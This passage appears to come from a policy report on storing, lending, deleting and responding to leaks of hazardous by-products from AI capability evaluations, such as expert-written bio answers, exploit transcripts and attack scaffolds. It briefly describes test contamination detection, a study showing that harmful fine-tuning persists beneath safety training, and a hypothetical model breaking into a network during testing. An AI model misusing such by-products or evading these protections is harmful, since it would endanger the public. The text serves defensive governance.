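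Each checker may also become another holder of the material, but a checker doesn't always need all of it. If experts have misgraded 5% of a large set of answers, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The checker has to draw the sample, because a developer could choose answers it knew were fine. A sample that small won't measure the error rate precisely, but it could expose careless grading without anyone outside the company seeing the other answers.

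### Whether data controls could slow the response to an outbreak

Restricting biological data could also do harm during an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers what would have happened if the data levels had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have been classified as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

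*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), the version of the proposal published in *Science*, recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But a panel might not meet soon enough. In January 2020 nobody knew that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic, and even a short delay in lifting restrictions could have slowed work on vaccines and tests.

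GISAID, which runs the largest database of viral genetic data, is an example of what can go wrong when one organisation controls access. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* reports complaints that GISAID has capriciously blocked some users, and warns that a similar interruption in access early in the next pandemic would be devastating.

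An automatic exemption would avoid some of the delay. For example, data on a newly discovered human virus could stay open for the first 90 days unless the panel voted to restrict it. This is risky because an attacker might specifically want to study an unfamiliar virus, and nobody could recall the data after the 90 days. But open data can save the most lives in the first weeks, so the exemption is probably worth the risk for sequences and basic laboratory measurements. It would be harder to justify for data from experiments that deliberately make a virus more dangerous.

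The objection is much weaker for most by-products of elicitation. Vaccine developers don't need 500 rated answers about bacteria or a scaffold for breaking into networks. But if a company has paid for new measurements of a virus to test a biological model, public health laboratories might want them within days. The custodian of such data should name in advance someone who can release it at short notice, and a deputy for when that person is on holiday.

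## Storing, lending and deleting hazardous by-products

A hazard level is useful only if people handle the file accordingly until somebody deletes the last copy. The evaluators METR and SecureBio have each published a description of how they protect sensitive material. Neither description includes a rule for when to delete it, though both organisations may have internal rules.

### How METR and SecureBio protect their material

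METR designed most of its confidentiality rules to protect information about unreleased models, but many of the rules would also suit hazardous files. As of February 2026 it had six confidentiality levels, from public information to information only one project team may see. The level appears at the start of document and channel names, so staff don't have to remember it. They can't share a document outside METR unless somebody has explicitly marked it for sharing.

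METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can run the model or read its transcripts. METR's agent software is public, but the team works on a private copy of the code for each evaluation. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps any specialist knowledge added for one test out of the public version.

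METR also lists easy ways to reveal confidential information by accident. A calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, or an employee may bet on a public forecasting site about something they know from work. Even a truthful denial can give information away, because if staff said "no" whenever METR didn't have access to a model, people would take a refusal to answer as a "yes". New employees practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses to review what went wrong.

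METR's levels measure secrecy rather than danger. An evaluator holding hazardous material would need to mark the danger separately. Otherwise, staff might relax the rules for a dangerous file once the model it came from was public.

SecureBio concentrates on protecting its tests. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared tasks. If a model scores 70% on the shared tasks but 50% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably seen some of the shared tasks before. Companies may not train on any part of the tests, and they receive only summary scores, so they can't work out which tasks to improve on. SecureBio may refuse to run an evaluation if it thinks the protections are inadequate.

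SecureBio uses a reference set called BioTIER and advice from academics, civil society and governments to decide what is too hazardous to include in its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

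### Encryption, access logs, watermarks and decoys

Encryption scrambles a file so that a thief who copies it cannot read it without the key. An authorised reader can still unscramble the file and photograph the screen. METR encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only approved devices can open them, which helps against a stolen password but not against a dishonest employee. Encryption can also become breakable with age, and a stolen laboratory procedure may still be dangerous by then.

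Access logs record who opened or changed a file and when. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using software to search the logs for unusual behaviour, such as a large download in the week before an employee leaves. They warn that such software produces false alarms unless it has good data on normal behaviour. With 200 employees working 250 days a year, a system that wrongly flagged one working day in a thousand would raise 50 false alarms a year, and staff might dismiss a real theft as another one. Logging also works only if every storage system and tool does it, and logs can't show what happens to a file after somebody downloads it.

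A custodian can limit how many records each person may download per day. At 20 a day, copying 500 rated answers would take 25 working days, which gives the custodian time to notice. This limit does not protect a single expert-written procedure.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies whose copy leaked. In a text, the custodian might choose ten places where either of two wordings would do and give each recipient a different combination, which allows 1,024 distinct copies. Unlike a canary string, a watermark of this kind has no obvious text for a thief to delete, but paraphrasing would remove it, and two recipients could find the differences by comparing copies. Bloomfield and colleagues add that somebody could plant another person's watermark to frame them, and that a watermark must not make the data less accurate. Changing a word in a laboratory procedure could make the procedure less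 accurate.

Decoys are false records that no legitimate user should need, so anyone who opens one attracts attention. For biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues imagine a realistic record with a subtle impossibility, such as a protein that wouldn't fold. An honest researcher could use a decoy by mistake. In a training set, it could teach a model something false, and in a test it could distort the score. A decoy also raises no alarm if a thief copies the whole folder and opens it elsewhere.

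Bloomfield and colleagues would require logs and download limits at every restricted level, and physical security keys and watermarks at all but the lowest of these levels. Data at the top two levels would stay in a locked environment.

### Bringing the code to the data

In a trusted research environment, people can analyse data without taking it away. The user sends a program to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that a checker has approved can leave. Health researchers already use patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

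Suppose a statistician wants to know how consistently experts rated 500 hazardous answers. The custodian gives her a few made-up answers in the same format, and she uses them to write and test her program. The custodian then runs the program on the real answers, using a machine with no internet connection, and sends her the result. She can publish a finding about the ratings without reading any of the answers.

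Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a checklist that covers the people, project, data, computer setting and outputs. For hazardous biology, Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the output check to catch dangerous sequences and instructions as well as private information.

Results that look harmless separately can reveal more when combined. If one program returns an average danger score of 3.42 for 500 answers, and another returns 3.409 for all but one of them, anyone can calculate that the missing answer scored 9. Rounding both averages to 3.4 would prevent this. The checker therefore has to compare each new result with earlier ones, including those given to other users who might be working together.

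Outputs are much harder to check when they are models, because weights can contain some of the training data and nobody can read through them to find it. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users from taking out the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. But a safety team may want to take out the weights of a classifier trained on dangerous answers, because the classifier has to run in the developer's product. The custodian could make an exception after testing what information can be extracted from the classifier, and assign it its own hazard level.

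Another option is confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data even from the people who run the computer. Bloomfield and colleagues think it may be very difficult or impossible to keep data hidden this way throughout a research project. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that secure enclaves, the protected areas where such computing happens, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

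For work that requires a person to read the text, Charnock and colleagues point to the on-site reading rooms and escorts that other industries use for outside auditors. A reading room with no phones or cameras makes copying difficult, but readers can still remember what they read.

Trusted research environments are expensive, and few have handled large AI training runs. They are probably worth the cost for a small collection of very hazardous files that many outsiders want to study. If nobody is likely to ask for a file, storing it offline or deleting it is cheaper and safer.

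### A nonprofit custodian for protein data

Microsoft researchers faced a similar storage problem after testing biological design software. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check customers' orders for dangerous proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that this software couldn't reliably detect some variants that open-source AI tools had redesigned. The researchers helped improve the software, which then caught far more of the variants most likely to work. They waited until the improvements were in wide use before publishing in *Science* in October 2025.

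Other scientists needed the data and code to check the results, but someone could also have misused them. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. Under the compromise described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) keeps the material and decides who may have it.

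Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, who employs them and how they intend to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.

The arrangement also covers the long term, which most agreements about test data probably don't. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. By contrast, an AI developer that stores its own by-products may run out of money, be sold or lose interest in a test from five years ago.

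An outside custodian is also less likely to have a commercial reason to hide an embarrassing result or reuse the data in a product. However, the transfer creates another copy unless the developer deletes its own. Approved users also receive copies, and if one of them leaks a file, it can't be recovered, even if they had promised to keep it secret. For the most dangerous tier, it would be safer for a custodian like IBBIS to run users' code itself than to send them copies.

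The protein data is also easier to manage than much of what an elicitation produces. The screening companies could fix the weakness, and the data should become less dangerous as they do. A hazardous laboratory procedure has no similar fix, so its custodian may need money for much longer, as well as a successor.

### Lending files to evaluators

Most loans are more routine, such as a developer sending transcripts to an outside evaluator. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on discussions with 39 experts to recommend that evaluators have a policy for how they store and send transcripts and how long they keep them. They also recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy the data afterwards and that accounts expire automatically. Google supported the project.

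Hurel and colleagues also rated the risks of each kind of access. They rated evaluation data high for accidental exposure but low for weaponisation. The weaponisation rating is reasonable for scores and descriptions of weaknesses, but too low for transcripts that contain a working exploit. They also marked the risk of access continuing too long as not applicable to evaluation data. But an evaluator that keeps a file after the project ends still has access to it, even if the evaluator's account has expired.

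Choosing recipients carefully doesn't always prevent leaks. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak was possible because each recipient had a complete copy.

A loan agreement for hazardous by-products should name the exact files, the people who may open them, the purpose and the return date. It should also forbid the borrower from passing the files to a subcontractor without permission. Publishing how long the borrower may keep the files would reveal nothing hazardous, and it would let outsiders ask whether both sides had kept to the limit. The accounts of the gpt-oss tests leave out this information.

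### What AI laws require developers to protect and keep

The main AI safety laws are mostly about models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights". The law doesn't require the same for datasets, scaffolds or transcripts.

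New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording about weights. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the security commitment in that chapter centres on protecting models from theft and unauthorised access. Servers that hold test data might benefit from the same protection, but only if they are part of the same infrastructure.

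| Law or code | What its security rules name | What developers must keep |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Anything they redact from a required public document, for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act | Unreleased weights | The same, for five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Models and the infrastructure they run on | Certain reports for at least five years; detailed safety and risk records for at least ten |

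artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the European retention periods.

A large developer could close the gap in the American laws by including by-products in its own framework. If it promised there to encrypt its hazardous datasets, both states would require it to do so. The final New York text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines also give the developer's lawyers a reason to advise against making the promise.

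The reporting rules have a similar gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Under both laws, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The theft of a dataset isn't listed, though deaths that followed it might count if a frontier model had contributed to them. A developer that lost an expert-written procedure would therefore probably not have to report the loss itself under either law.

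The five-year rule can require a developer to keep hazardous text. For example, if a developer drafts a public safety report that includes a dangerous sample answer and blacks out the answer before publication, it must keep the full text for five years. The simplest way to avoid this is to leave hazardous details out of the draft and refer to them by inventory number.

According to PYMNTS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to maintain detailed testing records, and to keep full copies of their safety protocols for as long as they offered a model plus five years. The final version dropped that wording. The European requirement to keep detailed records for ten years is now the most likely to conflict with a deletion plan. A company might meet it by keeping the questions, method and scores but not the dangerous answers, though it should get legal advice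 before relying on that.

### Export controls

Sending a file abroad can be illegal even when the recipient is trustworthy. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as physical goods, including some information about making listed pathogens and toxic chemicals. Emailing such information to a laboratory in another country may require a licence. Showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's country, so an evaluator could break the rules by sharing a file with foreign members of its own staff.

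Information that is already public is generally exempt from licensing. The most hazardous by-products are therefore the most likely to need a licence, since they are valuable because nobody has published them. A file can also lose its exemption as it grows. For example, the sentences in a model's answer might all come from published papers, but an expert might then add a correction that has not been published.

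SecureBio says it takes legal advice on export controls, as the WMDP team did. A custodian should get this advice before the first loan and record it in the inventory, with the countries and people it covers. Nobody should publish the material to make it exempt from the controls.

### When a lawsuit stops a deletion

In American civil cases, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company.

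Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this undermined its privacy promises to users, but it had to keep storing new conversations until late September.

Hazardous transcripts could easily become evidence. If a model broke into a real company's network during a test, the transcript would show what the testers had told it and when they could have noticed the break-in. It might also contain a working exploit. Deleting the transcript would protect other networks, but it would also destroy the best record of what happened and make the developer look as though it were hiding its mistakes.

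A sensible compromise is to stop the deletion and tighten access. The company can move the transcript to encrypted storage that two people have to open together, and remove every other copy once its lawyers agree. It can ask the court to keep the hazardous parts out of the public file and let a neutral expert examine them. The other side's lawyers may still need access, and the company would then have to add each of them to its inventory of holders.

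Companies should set their deletion schedules before any dispute begins. A company that has for years deleted all hazardous transcripts after 12 months can explain why an old one is gone. It would have more trouble explaining a schedule it adopted the week after an accident.

There can also be good safety reasons to keep a file, as when Anthropic found incidents by rereading old transcripts. The custodian should ask anyone who wants to keep a hazardous file to name a specific use and a review date. A possible future use shouldn't be enough, because almost any file might be useful one day.

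### Deleting a dataset

There is no widely accepted procedure for deleting elicitation by-products. The earlier example of a microbiologist's 300 answers about failed cell cultures can show what such a procedure would involve once the developer has finished the test and no longer needs the answers.

1. **Check for a duty to keep them.** The custodian asks the legal team about lawsuits, investigations and retention laws. If there is such a duty, the custodian locks the files away and sets a date to ask again.
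2. **Find the copies.** The inventory is the starting point. The custodian also searches for the canary string and several distinctive phrases, asks everyone who worked on the project, and looks in shared folders, training sets and backups. Renamed copies such as "bio_qa_v3" are the easiest to miss.
3. **Keep a harmless summary and a hash.** The summary might state that the set had 300 expert-written answers on cell culture, which models trained on it, how much their scores rose and what hazard level it had. A second person checks that it gives nothing away. The hash is a digital fingerprint that can later show whether a leaked file is the same one.
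4. **Delete the files.** One person approves the deletion and another carries it out, so that nobody can destroy evidence alone.
5. **Get confirmation from outsiders.** The microbiologist, the contractor platform and the outside grader each confirm in writing what they deleted, from which devices and accounts, and when.
6. **Record the decision.** The record gives the date, the reason, who approved it and any copies that remain.

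A single hash of the whole dataset can't identify a partial leak, because changing even one character produces a completely different hash. If somebody leaked 40 of the 300 answers, the hash of those 40 wouldn't match the stored one. Hashing each answer separately solves most of this problem. Very short answers also need a random number added before hashing, to prevent guessing. The custodian should store that number separately.

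Backups are often the last copies to disappear. If the company can't delete single files from a backup, the record should give the date when the backup expires, and somebody should check on that date that it has been deleted. A better method is to encrypt each hazardous dataset with its own key from the beginning. Destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, even those in backups that nobody can edit. This doesn't work for copies that somebody has already decrypted, or if the same backup contains the key.

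A contractor's written confirmation does not prove that the data has been deleted. A form that lists the places where copies are likely to remain, such as a laptop's cloud backup, works better than a single line stating that the contractor has deleted the data. Asking soon after the project ends also helps, because people change jobs and lose old passwords. The custodian should keep each outsider on the inventory with the date of the confirmation, in case another copy turns up.

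### What remains after deletion

Deleting a dataset doesn't remove copies that nobody knows about, or what a model has already learned from the data. A model trained on the data needs its own entry in the inventory, even if it has since had safety training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on 1,000 harmful examples and then gave them safety training. These models refused harmful requests about as reliably as models that had received only the safety training. But when the researchers gave both groups a little more harmful training, the first group began to comply sooner.

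Above all, deletion doesn't erase what people remember, as Urbina and colleagues recognised with their toxic molecules. The microbiologist will still know why cell cultures fail, and a reviewer who learned an unpublished trick from her answers will remember it.

Deletion reduces risk most when the material is hard to remember. Hardly anyone could recall 500 danger ratings or a long genetic sequence, so deleting those removes most of the risk. A surprising idea or a short list of steps is easy to remember after one reading, so limiting the number of readers beforehand does more good than careful deletion afterwards. A project can also divide the work so that each reviewer sees only one part of a procedure, although somebody then has to check that the parts fit together.

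Secrecy agreements and training make people less likely to repeat what they know, but they are less effective at preventing accidental disclosure. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. For example, an engineer who remembers that an approach worked may suggest it to the next client without remembering where it came from. The custodian should keep a list of everyone who has read the most hazardous files, so there is someone to ask if the contents appear elsewhere.

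### The first steps after a leak

Hurel and colleagues call for developers and evaluators to agree on how to respond when sensitive material escapes. Until they do, each custodian needs its own plan, prepared in advance, with the names and telephone numbers of the people to contact.

After a file is stolen, the custodian should first close the route by which it got out, for example by disabling an account or a shared link. The custodian should save the logs at the same time, because many systems delete them after a few weeks. Wiping the affected computer can destroy the only record of what the thief took.

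The custodian should next find out what has leaked. The inventory shows what was in the folder, hashes can confirm that a leaked file matches a stored one, and a watermark may show whose copy it was. The custodian should also consider what the thief could combine the leaked material with. For example, a thief who steals a set of ratings could match them to answers that leaked months earlier.

Then the custodian should privately tell the people who can reduce the harm, who depend on what has leaked:

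| What leaked | Whom to tell first | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for an unrepaired flaw | The software's maintainers | Hurry out a repair or switch off the affected feature |
| Biological or chemical procedure | The government agency responsible for such threats | Alert suppliers and watch for suspicious orders |
| Scaffold for cyberattacks | AI companies and security firms | Look for its traces and block accounts that use it |
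| Training data or test answers | AI developers | Remove copies from their training data |
| Names of the experts involved | The experts themselves | Watch for suspicious messages and protect their accounts |

These warnings should contain no more of the leaked material than the recipient needs. For instance, AI developers could search their training data for the canary string and a few harmless phrases without receiving the dataset. The custodian should also check its contracts, which may require it to warn a client or evaluator within a certain number of hours.

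The *Spycatcher* case suggests that asking a website privately to remove the file is usually better than complaining in public. Some copies will probably remain. If the file has already spread widely and people are in danger, a public warning may do more good than harm, especially if the file is an exploit and users can protect themselves by updating their software.

Journalists may ask whether a leaked file is genuine. If the custodian confirms that it is, every reader learns that the contents are worth studying, much as they would from expert ratings of a set of answers. If the custodian denies the fakes but declines to comment on the rest, people can infer which file is real, a problem METR warns its staff about. The custodian therefore needs to give the same answer every time, starting with the first fake it is asked about.
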